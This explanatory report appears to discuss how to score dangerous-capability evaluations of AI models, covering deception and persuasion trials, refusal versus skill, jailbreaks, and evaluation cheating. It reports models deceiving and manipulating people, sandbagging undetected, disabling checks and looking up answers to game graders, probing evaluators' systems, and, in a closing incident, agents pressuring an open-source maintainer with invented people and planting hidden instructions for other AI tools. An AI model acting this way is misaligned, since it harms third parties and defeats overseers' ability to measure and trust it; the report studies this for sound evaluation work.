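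The trial also shows why it is worth recording whether the target noticed the deception, because a failed lie can make later ones less likely to work, just as a break-in that sets off an alert can hinder later attempts. When a quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, Claude's later success with that person fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders had no significant drop. Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 points with each question. A ten-question average therefore understates how dangerous Claude was at the start and overstates how dangerous it would be to someone who had caught it lying.

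People's actions can be a better guide to harm than their beliefs. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) imitated a romance scam, in which the scammer builds trust through friendly conversation before asking for something. In this week-long study, 46% of participants complied with the language model's request and 18% complied with the human's. The gap suggests that the model was better than the humans at getting people to comply. But some participants might also have complied with an honest friend's request, so the 46% does not show how much the deception contributed.

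### Deception that nobody asked for

Measuring a model's propensity to deceive requires a different test, in which nobody tells it to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues gave eight models ordinary goals, such as persuading a buyer to visit a house, and found deception in about 26% of the models' turns. That instruction was harmless but gave the model a reason to exaggerate, so the rate might have been lower if the model had nothing to gain from exaggerating.

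*DecepEval* (2026) measures how much a reason to deceive affects how often a model does so. It has 1,532 test cases from 28 professional settings, each in a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. Deception increased in the second version across nine leading models, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral one. A model that went from 2% to 12% would show the same 10-point increase as one that went from 30% to 40%, but the second would be far less honest in ordinary use.

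MASK's scenarios also apply pressure. Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. MASK defines honesty as 100% minus the lying rate, so cases where a model evades the question, refuses or has no consistent belief all count towards its honesty score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%, but no model in the comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 percentage points of its score come from these other cases.

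MASK also includes lies that are arguably prompted. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of scenario. One is a request to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and another is a request to produce disinformation. A model that lies in these scenarios is doing what the user wants, which is a failure to refuse rather than a habit of lying unasked. Combining the six kinds into one rate hides this distinction.

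A model may deceive people often without doing it successfully. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured both frequency and success in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy or toward a risky investment. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other, they told it to pursue its goal without deceiving people or inventing misinformation.

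In the policy conversations, the frequency of manipulative tactics was a poor predictor of how much the model changed people's views. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of its responses when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions changed views about equally well, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, although this is only a correlation.

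These experiments supplied the manipulation results in Google's model report for Gemini 3 Pro, but only the later paper reported how often the model used manipulative tactics. The measure of success was broader than deception because it counted any change toward the model's goal, whether the model had used a trick or a good argument, and an appeal to fear can be truthful. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, so a single manipulation score would hide how much its results varied by subject.

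### Persuasion by true or false means

Persuasion studies measure how far a model can move people's opinions, whether or not it misleads them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI models moved it by about 13. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

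The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the models provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced them to write at human speed and length, this fell to about 12, and they did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Persuading people with many claims is deceptive only if some of the claims are false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Evaluators therefore have to check the claims themselves, because a lack of complaints is very weak evidence of honesty.

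The measured effect also depends on when belief is measured the second time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Both numbers are useful, but the first would matter more for a fraud that needs only one bank transfer.

Researchers can find out how much of a model's influence depends on falsehood by forbidding it to say false things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points, and 22.8% of its checked claims were clearly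 false.

When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, the share of false claims fell to 5.9% and the increase in belief fell to about 4.6 points. Its ability to argue people out of a conspiracy theory hardly changed. So roughly 7 points of the 12-point increase seem to have depended on the model being allowed to mislead, although the groups compared were recruited separately.

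The remaining 4.6 points are hard to classify under any simple definition of deception. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so a model told to be accurate still led people toward false beliefs. Its few remaining false claims may explain part of this, and a misleading selection of true facts may explain the rest. An evaluator who counts only false statements would miss the misleading selection, and one who counts only changes in belief would classify even a well-informed argument as deception.

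### Simulated and human targets

Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, so many tests have the model deceive another model instead. Abdulhai and colleagues did this in their house-selling scenario. But a language model may be easier to fool than a person, and there is some evidence that it is. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested messages promoting environmentally friendly behaviour on simulated and real participants. The simulated participants became keener on such behaviour than the real ones did, and reported changes in what they did when the real ones reported none.

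But simulated targets are not always more gullible than people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used online debates in which the original posters had confirmed whether a reply changed their minds. Models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They were also harder to persuade when researchers asked them to judge the debate as an outsider instead of playing the original poster. Tests on models might therefore understate the danger of a romance scam, which relies on affection, and overstate the danger of a fake expert.

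Simulated targets may be unreliable even for comparing models, because they may not all be too gullible by the same amount. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that the ranking of leading models as persuaders depended on which simulated target the researchers used. The target can also change the persuader's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

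The case for simulated targets is that researchers can't ethically do serious harm to real people. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investments, food supplements and charities in their experiments, put only small bonuses at stake, and explained the deception afterwards. Costello and colleagues followed each conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory with one that corrected its false claims. In their first experiment, people's belief in the theory ended up 5.8 points lower than at the start. A correction can undo a belief formed minutes earlier, but it would do little for someone who had lost their savings.

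The low stakes in human trials affect how participants behave. People who can lose only a small bonus may not bother to check what they hear, or they may be unusually suspicious because they know they are in an experiment. Human trials are better evidence about people than simulations are, but they don't measure how often a model would succeed at a serious fraud. As a compromise, evaluators could run the same low-stakes deception on people and on simulated targets, and publish the difference in success rates. They could then use simulated targets to test more dangerous lies, though a difference measured on quiz questions may not hold for a plea from a supposed relative in hospital.

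## What should a report say when the model refuses or safeguards block it?

A model told to pose as a relative in hospital may refuse, or it may write a message that fools nobody. Nobody loses money in either case, so a grader that looks only for harm gives both runs zero. A report can tell them apart by splitting the chance of a harmful success into willingness and skill:

P(harmful success) = P(complies) × P(succeeds | complies).

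P(complies) is the chance that the model complies with a request, and P(succeeds | complies) is the chance that it succeeds when it does. Suppose one model complies with 20% of requests and succeeds at 80% of those, while another complies with every request and succeeds at 16%. Both score 16%, because 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 × 0.16 = 0.16.

If somebody removes the refusals, the cautious model's score rises from 16% to 80%. The clumsy model's score stays at 16% because it wasn't refusing in the first place. The cautious model's developer therefore needs to make its refusals hard to get around and prevent theft of the model. The clumsy model's developer could reduce the harm by training it to refuse, and should worry about the next version, because any gain in skill would lead to more harmful successes.

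The fivefold figure holds only if the cautious model would do as well on the requests it refused as on those it accepted. If it accepts only mild requests, and these are also the easy ones, 80% overstates its skill.

### Scoring refusal and skill separately

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures refusal separately from task performance. The benchmark has 110 malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment, which the researchers expanded to 440 by varying the wording. The models work with simulated tools. In one task, the model has to find a passport forger and order a fake passport. The grader checks whether it used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and gives partial credit. A separate judge model checks for refusals. The researchers also wrote a harmless version of each task, in this case reporting a lost passport to a consulate,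 and the models almost never refused these.

| Model | Harm score, all runs | Refused | Harm score, runs without a refusal | Score, harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 70.5% | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 22.0% | 77.5% | 79.9% |

These models are now old, but their results show how misleading the overall score can be. Sonnet and Llama have almost the same harm score, although Sonnet was about twice as good at the tasks it attempted. GPT-4o mini looks more dangerous than GPT-4o only because it refused less often.

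The researchers then tried a general method of getting past refusals. Sonnet's refusal rate fell to 16.7% and its harm score rose about fivefold, to 68.7%. Llama's harm score hardly changed because it still refused 63.2% of the time. Its results on the harmless versions suggest that its score would have reached only about 44% even without refusals.

When a model refuses most requests, the estimate of its skill depends on few runs. Sonnet's 91.0% comes from about 39 of the 264 public test tasks. On a private set of 132 tasks, it scored only 37.4% on the 35 or so that it didn't refuse. Each basic task appears in four versions, so those 35 might represent as few as nine different tasks. The harmless versions give a steadier estimate because they cover the whole set, but a harmless task, such as writing to a consulate, may be slightly easier than its harmful counterpart, such as dealing with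 a forger.

Counting refusals separately can also explain a low score. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of harmful tasks on the web, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer tasks than the other models, but it also refused 57.6% of the direct requests. Its low score was therefore at least partly due to refusals rather than poor web skills.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards would normally block. Even when the model answers, the answer may be useless. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much quality is lost. Judging the quality of bomb instructions takes an expert, so they used maths and biology questions with known answers and made models treat those subjects as forbidden.

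They also wanted to test the refusals that a developer had trained into a model, so they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs and other harmful things. They kept a problem only if the model could solve the same one about unicorns or magic potions, which helped rule out strange wording as the cause of any errors. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

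tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If accuracy drops from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. Of the eight jailbreaks tested, some barely reduced the model's accuracy, while others reduced its accuracy in maths by up to 92%, even when they were about equally good at stopping refusals. In *AgentHarm*, by contrast, Sonnet scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it carried out after a jailbreak, almost exactly its score on the harmless versions. But *AgentHarm* tested only one kind of jailbreak.

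The tax seems to be smaller for more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. But Opus 4.6 lost 40% in a preliminary test on a task that required it to act rather than answer questions. A 40% loss would reduce the cautious model's 80% to 48%, which is three times its original score instead of five. Developers can't count on such a loss to protect the public, because it depends on the model, the task and the jailbreak.

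### Results with safeguards off and on

Evaluators who want to measure skill try to bring P(complies) as close to 1 as they can, so they use low-refusal versions of models and switch off the classifiers that would interrupt a run. If they tested only the cautious model's public version, they would learn nothing about its skill from four runs in five. The result with safeguards off estimates what an attacker could do if the protections failed, and the developer can use it to judge how strong those protections need to be.

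A low score with safeguards off is fairly reassuring about the public model, which would presumably give no more help with its safeguards on. Hong and colleagues' biology trial was run with the classifiers off, which makes its null result more informative. A high score with safeguards off is much weaker evidence about the public model, because the safeguards might block nearly all of the harmful help.

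A claim about what the public can do with a model therefore also needs a result from the same tasks and budget with the safeguards on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes an attack in 60% of runs with safeguards off and 3% with them on. A report should not present the 60% as any customer's chance of breaking into a network, or the 3% as evidence that the model is bad at hacking.

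The 3% also depends on how hard the testers tried to get past the safeguards. Sonnet's harm score rose from 13.5% to 68.7% when the researchers added a jailbreak and changed nothing else. Plain requests show what a casual user could get, so a report that makes claims about determined attackers needs results from testers who tried to defeat the safeguards. The report should also say whether the model refused or a classifier stopped the run. A developer can loosen a classifier without changing the model, and a run that a classifier cut short doesn't show whether the attack would have worked.

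Even the public model's safeguards may vary between users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI can make Astra refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so a single safeguards-on score would not describe every customer. The overview reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, but it does not give Astra's scores on the same cyber tasks both with and without safeguards. Readers would need both scores to judge how much of Astra's skill the safeguards block.

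### Did it refuse, or was it unable?

Telling refusal from inability is harder in practice than the formula suggests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on tests by government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and elsewhere. They tested two unnamed models in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. A model passed a task if it behaved safely. When the request was malicious, it had to refuse outright. But some tasks hid a malicious instruction in material the model had to read, and it could pass these simply by not acting on the instruction.

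On the tasks about sensitive information, one model passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team examined the transcripts and concluded that the model was less capable in Farsi rather than more careful. Its tools failed more often in Farsi, and both models often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. The gap is only about six tasks out of 79, each tried once, so the transcripts are stronger evidence than the pass rates.

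A model can be more willing to carry out harmful requests in one language than in another, but less skilled at them. Both models refused in English to pose as a phone company's customer service agent and trick somebody into changing a PIN, but carried out the same request in Telugu. Both were also less skilled in Telugu, and one left 36% of its fraud tasks partly done, compared with 14% in English.

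A model's words may not match its actions. The South Korean team found runs in which a model warned against a task and then did it, and others in which it began a harmful action and refused only in its final message. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a later study that uses the measures from *AgentHarm*, counts a task as refused if the model refuses at any point in the run. The same label therefore covers a model that stops partway through a task and one that emails someone's bank details to a stranger before declining to help. The separate harm score would still reflect the damage, so readers need both scores, and preferably a note of when the model refused.

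Judge models make this problem worse. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case, a judge identified that the model had started a harmful task but still labelled the run an outright refusal.

Such errors can distort the estimate of skill without changing the overall score. Suppose that in 100 runs a model refuses 60 times, starts and then stalls 20 times, and succeeds 20 times. If the grader counts the stalled runs as compliance, the model complies 40% of the time and succeeds in 50% of the runs it attempts. If the grader counts them as refusals, the model complies 20% of the time and succeeds in 100% of the runs it attempts. The overall score is 20% either way, but the estimate of what the model could do without refusals doubles.

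Some failures show neither refusal nor inability. The annotators marked a run "NA" when a technical fault made it impossible to tell whether the model would have behaved safely. In a separate set of hacking tests on two other models, a keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files and unavailable services, in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. The model with more faults also gave up in roughly 40% of its failed runs, sometimes saying the challenge was too difficult. Giving up isn't a refusal, and it is weak evidence of inability because a little more persistence might have been enough.

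The South Korean team recommended calculating the refusal rate separately, because the pass rate combined refusing harmful requests with completing harmless ones. The French team suggested measuring how often a model both accepts a malicious request and completes it, which is the left-hand side of the formula. If a report gave both rates and listed stalled runs, abandoned runs and technical faults separately, readers could recalculate the skill estimate under a different definition of refusal.

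### Failing on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to record because the model appears to attempt the task. Suppose the cautious model deliberately failed the 80% of tasks it had been refusing. It would appear to comply every time and succeed 16% of the time, like the clumsy model, and its refusal rate would be zero.

OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra tends to do so, and OpenAI also found that it was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Still, the result makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one, because a skilled model can fail a 32-step attack on purpose, while an unskilled model can complete one only by luck or cheating.

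## How should a success obtained by cheating on the test be counted?

A model that completes a task without luck may still lack the skill the evaluators wanted to measure. For example, GPT-4o had to take down a server by exploiting a particular flaw in the server's software. Instead, it sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was still running, so it recorded a success.

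Hamin and Edelman wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body. They define a model as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the task was built, and solves it in a way that makes the measurement invalid. CAISI's *Background* explains that a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that its solution was unwelcome, because the score misleads readers either way.

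### Finding the answer and fooling the grader

CAISI divides cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer. Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past hacking competitions, and competitors have posted walkthroughs of many of them online. GPT-5 downloaded one, searched it for text in the flag's format, and submitted what it found. The answer can also leak from the test itself. CAISI discovered that models had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where somebody had accidentally left it.

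In grader gaming, the model exploits a weakness in the scoring, as GPT-4o did when it crashed the server. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had to fix a bug that made an internal check in a program fail. It switched off the check instead, and the program passed its tests with the bug still there.

Cutting off the internet would have stopped GPT-5 from finding the walkthrough, but GPT-4o didn't need the internet to flood the server. Cutting it off would also have blocked legitimate research, since human hackers read documentation and download tools. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but lets models in its cyber tests install software and visit approved sites.

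CAISI found these cases by searching the transcripts of tests it had already run. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models review each transcript along with the original score, the intended solution, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating on that benchmark. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5. People checked every successful cheat in the published results. Giving the reviewers the intended solution helped a lot. Without it, they had mistaken honest solutions for cheats because capture-the-flag designers hide flags in so many ways.

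Reviewers found successful cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts and 4.8% of those from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark in which GPT-4o crashed the server. These rates are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

The averages also hide large differences between models and between tasks. Of the 11 models tested on Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded by looking up answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, grader gaming occurred in 0.2% of transcripts, all from o4-mini, which did it on 5 of 498 tasks (1%). On CVE-Bench, cheating was concentrated in particular tasks, where several models found the same loopholes. An evaluation with a low overall rate of cheating could therefore still give badly wrong results for one task or one model.

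### Three ways to count the same runs

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly in four runs, succeeds by cheating in three, and fails in three. Its success rate is

- 4/10 = 40% if the cheats count as failures,
- 7/10 = 70% if they count as successes,
- 4/7 = 57% if the evaluator drops them.

The evaluator wants to know what the model would have done in those three runs without the loophole. It might have failed all three or solved all three, so its honest success rate over the ten runs would have been between 40% and 70%. Dropping those runs amounts to assuming that the model would have succeeded in them as often as it did in the other seven. This overestimates the rate if models cheat mainly when they are stuck, and underestimates it if they take shortcuts on tasks they could easily have solved.

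CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators can discard cheats when they are rare and may need to score them as failures when they are common. When cheats are rare, the choice hardly matters. If 1,000 runs include 400 legitimate successes and 3 cheats, the success rate is 40.0% with the cheats scored as failures, 40.1% with them discarded, and 40.3% with them counted as successes. When cheats are common, it would be better to close the loophole and repeat the runs, if the evaluator has the time and money.

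Evaluators also have to decide how to count failed attempts to cheat. CAISI found that these were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, all 14 models in one comparison sometimes tried to guess the flag from clues in the task description, and none ever guessed correctly. Suppose that in one of the four honest successes above, the model guessed wrong before solving the task properly. Failing every run that contains an attempt to cheat would lower the score from 40% to 30%, even though the guess contributed nothing. For measuring skill, it makes more sense to fail only the runs whose success depended on the cheat.

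### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a then-unreleased OpenAI model. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

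METR calculated Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in all three ways.

| How cheats are counted | The ten invented runs | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | 70% | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

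Counting the cheats as successes raises the score of the invented runs by less than a factor of two, but it raises Sol's horizon more than twentyfold. This is partly because a time horizon magnifies changes in the success rate. On the simple curve p = h/(h + t), where t is the length of the task, the horizon is

h = t × p/(1 − p).

If the ten invented runs were all on 16-hour tasks, the horizon would be about 11 hours with the cheats counted as failures, 21 hours with them dropped, and 37 hours with them counted as successes. The horizon rises even faster as failures become rare, so a 95% success rate on the same tasks would give 304 hours.

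The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Cheating on a few of those five can therefore change most of the evidence about what the model can do on tasks that long.

Excluding the successes obtained by cheating gave METR the least useful of the estimates for which it could calculate an interval. It left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

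METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's skill at software and research tasks was not significantly beyond that of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable judgment, but a trend is poor evidence about whether a new model has departed from it. OpenAI's scores could also include successful cheats, unless somebody checked those transcripts too.

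In November 2026, METR updated its test with tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More long tasks should make an estimate depend less on a few runs, but METR would still have to decide how to score a model that cheats on many of them.

### Can a cheat show real skill?

The main reason to count cheats as failures is that the score should measure what its name suggests. If a test of writing exploits gives credit for crashing servers, nobody can use the score to judge how well a model writes exploits. Giving credit for cheats also penalizes models that follow the rules. If two models each solve a task properly in four of ten attempts, but one also cheats successfully in three others, that model would score 70% and the other 40%.

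However, hacking largely means getting into systems by routes their owners didn't plan for. A model that breaks into the computer running the test and steals the flag has still hacked a computer, even though it hasn't solved the challenge. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to get help with a test, and it would be strange to treat that only as a failure to answer the test's questions. An evaluator who records only a zero for such a run loses some of the best available evidence about the model's hacking ability.

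Counting cheats as failures is also less cautious in a dangerous-capability evaluation than on an ordinary benchmark. There, the strict count keeps customers from overrating a product, but when the skill is dangerous, it makes the model look safer. Suppose a developer has promised to add protections once a model succeeds at an attack half the time. The ten invented runs would trigger those protections at 57% or 70%, but not at the strict count of 40%. A model could stay below the threshold because it cheated on tasks it could have solved without cheating.

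GPT-4o's server crash is a good test of both positions. The task called for a specially formatted request that would send the server into an endless loop, which required understanding the flaw and working out how to trigger it. GPT-4o instead flooded the server, which required no knowledge of the flaw. Flooding would presumably have worked just as well if the flaw had already been fixed, so the run was a failure as a test of writing exploits.

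But anyone who relied on that server would have lost access to it either way. GPT-4o could take down this particular machine. That isn't evidence of much skill, because flooding is a crude and familiar method, and a server that limits the size of incoming requests might have survived it. Flooding also wouldn't help with the CVE-Bench tasks that require the model to create a file on the server. The crash supports a modest claim about attacking unprotected servers, which a report can make in a sentence without adding the run to the exploit score.

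GPT-4o also had no clear warning that the crash wouldn't count. CAISI's old instructions restricted the model to the information, files and machines it had been given, but did not require it to use the flaw. The new instructions do, and they add that taking down the server any other way counts as a failed attempt. This should make the score fairer and provide better evidence about skill, since a model told that a flood won't count has more reason to try the exploit.

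Looking up answers is usually easier to classify. GPT-5's success with the Cybench walkthrough is almost no evidence of hacking skill, because companies don't publish instructions for breaking into their own networks. But real attackers do search for published exploits for known flaws, and CAISI's CVE-Bench rules forbid models from doing so. The ban makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a model can write the exploit itself, but the score will then understate what someone could do with the same model and a search engine. CAISI warns more generally that rules against legitimate strategies can hide what a model could do in a realistic setting.

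Evaluators can judge a cheat by whether the same move would work against the real systems that the test imitates. Finding a flag left in a configuration file by mistake is weak evidence that a model could break into a company's network. Escaping a well-secured test environment is much stronger evidence, because companies use similar barriers to protect their own systems.

Designers can avoid part of the dispute by not prescribing an attack route. Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by AISI, has no planted attack path. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. On a network like this, an unexpected route counts as a success. Evaluators still have to watch for models that leave the network or get the answer from the grader.

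### Giving cheating its own rate

How often models cheat is also worth measuring for its own sake, because a model that takes forbidden shortcuts in a test may also take them in real use. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models attempted to cheat on its capture-the-flag tasks. AISI used a language model to search the transcripts for actions that went outside a task's scope or broke its explicit rules. All five models attempted to cheat without being prompted to.

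The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The GPT-5.4 rate is based on 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11.3% to 17.5%. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models.

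These rates of attempted cheating don't show how much the cheating inflated scores. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. Sol attempted to cheat less often than GPT-5.4 on AISI's tasks, yet Sol's cheating ruined METR's measurement. The effect on a score depends on whether the cheats work and which tasks they affect, so a report needs to count successful cheats as well as attempts.

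It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend, but it tested only five models from two companies, too few to rule one out. It suggests that how developers train a model has a large influence. In a study cited by CAISI, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

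The two results may be compatible if capable models are especially likely to cheat when honest work can't succeed. One of AISI's own tests fits this explanation. The testers had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure infrastructure. One incident is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it shows why evaluators should check that a task can be solved before they interpret a model's failure.

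Asking models whether they cheated would underestimate how often they cheat. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is also an unreliable guide. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the forbidden action in 87% of its cheating cases, and Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the action in 40%. A report should therefore explain how the evaluators looked for cheating. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper that CAISI, AISI and other evaluators have since written on building and checking transcript-review tools.

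The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has built a separate benchmark for cheating, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. These rates can't be compared directly with AISI's because the tasks are different. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often it detects cheating.

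Different definitions can produce different rates from the same transcripts. GPT-4o attacked the server it was supposed to attack, and CAISI's old instructions did not forbid flooding it. The crash might not count as cheating under AISI's definition, which depends on a task's scope and explicit rules, but it clearly does under CAISI's. For the ten invented runs, a report could list four honest successes, three successes by cheating and three failures. It could also state how many runs contained any attempt to cheat, which definition the evaluators used, and what they had told the model it was allowed to do.

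## How should harm done outside the permitted task be recorded?

In July 2026, an AI agent working on one of AISI's hacking exercises tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. This was the most serious thing any model did in that evaluation, but a grader that checked only for a hidden string would not have recorded it, because the failed attempt brought the agent no closer to solving the exercise.

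An unsanctioned action is something a model does during a run that the evaluators did not authorise. It can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, whereas cheating makes a score unreliable. The Hugging Face break-in was both an unsanctioned action and cheating.

### Separate entries for outcome and conduct

Evaluators need to record whether the model solved the task and, separately, whether it stayed within bounds. This gives four kinds of run.

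| | Stayed within bounds | Went outside them |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved the task** | Evidence of the skill the test was built to measure | The success may depend on the violation |
| **Did not solve it** | A low score and nothing else to report | A low score that may hide the worst conduct in the evaluation |

Out-of-bounds actions are easiest to miss in failed runs. Evaluators have good reason to check successful runs for cheating, since those determine the score, but a reviewer who reads only those transcripts won't see what the model did when it failed.

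OpenAI has built a test that records attacks outside the permitted task separately from success at the task itself. It took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic set of capture-the-flag tasks, and planted a decoy flag, known as a honeypot, in the surrounding systems, which the model had no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never attacked them, and it captured the real flag in 1.3% of runs.

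Astra therefore stayed within bounds in all its runs but solved only 1.3% of them. A grader that accepted either flag might have ranked Sol above Astra. A grader that checked only the real flag would have made Astra look almost useless and would not have recorded that Astra left the decoys alone.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two ranges. It did 122 runs in total, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It also gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

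AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, carried out 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two in a single run. Besides the attempt on the open-source project, agents sent deceptive messages and harmful files to real people, and left hidden instructions where other AI tools might find and follow them. One agent also posted public offers to work with other agents on the same challenge, and directions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these.

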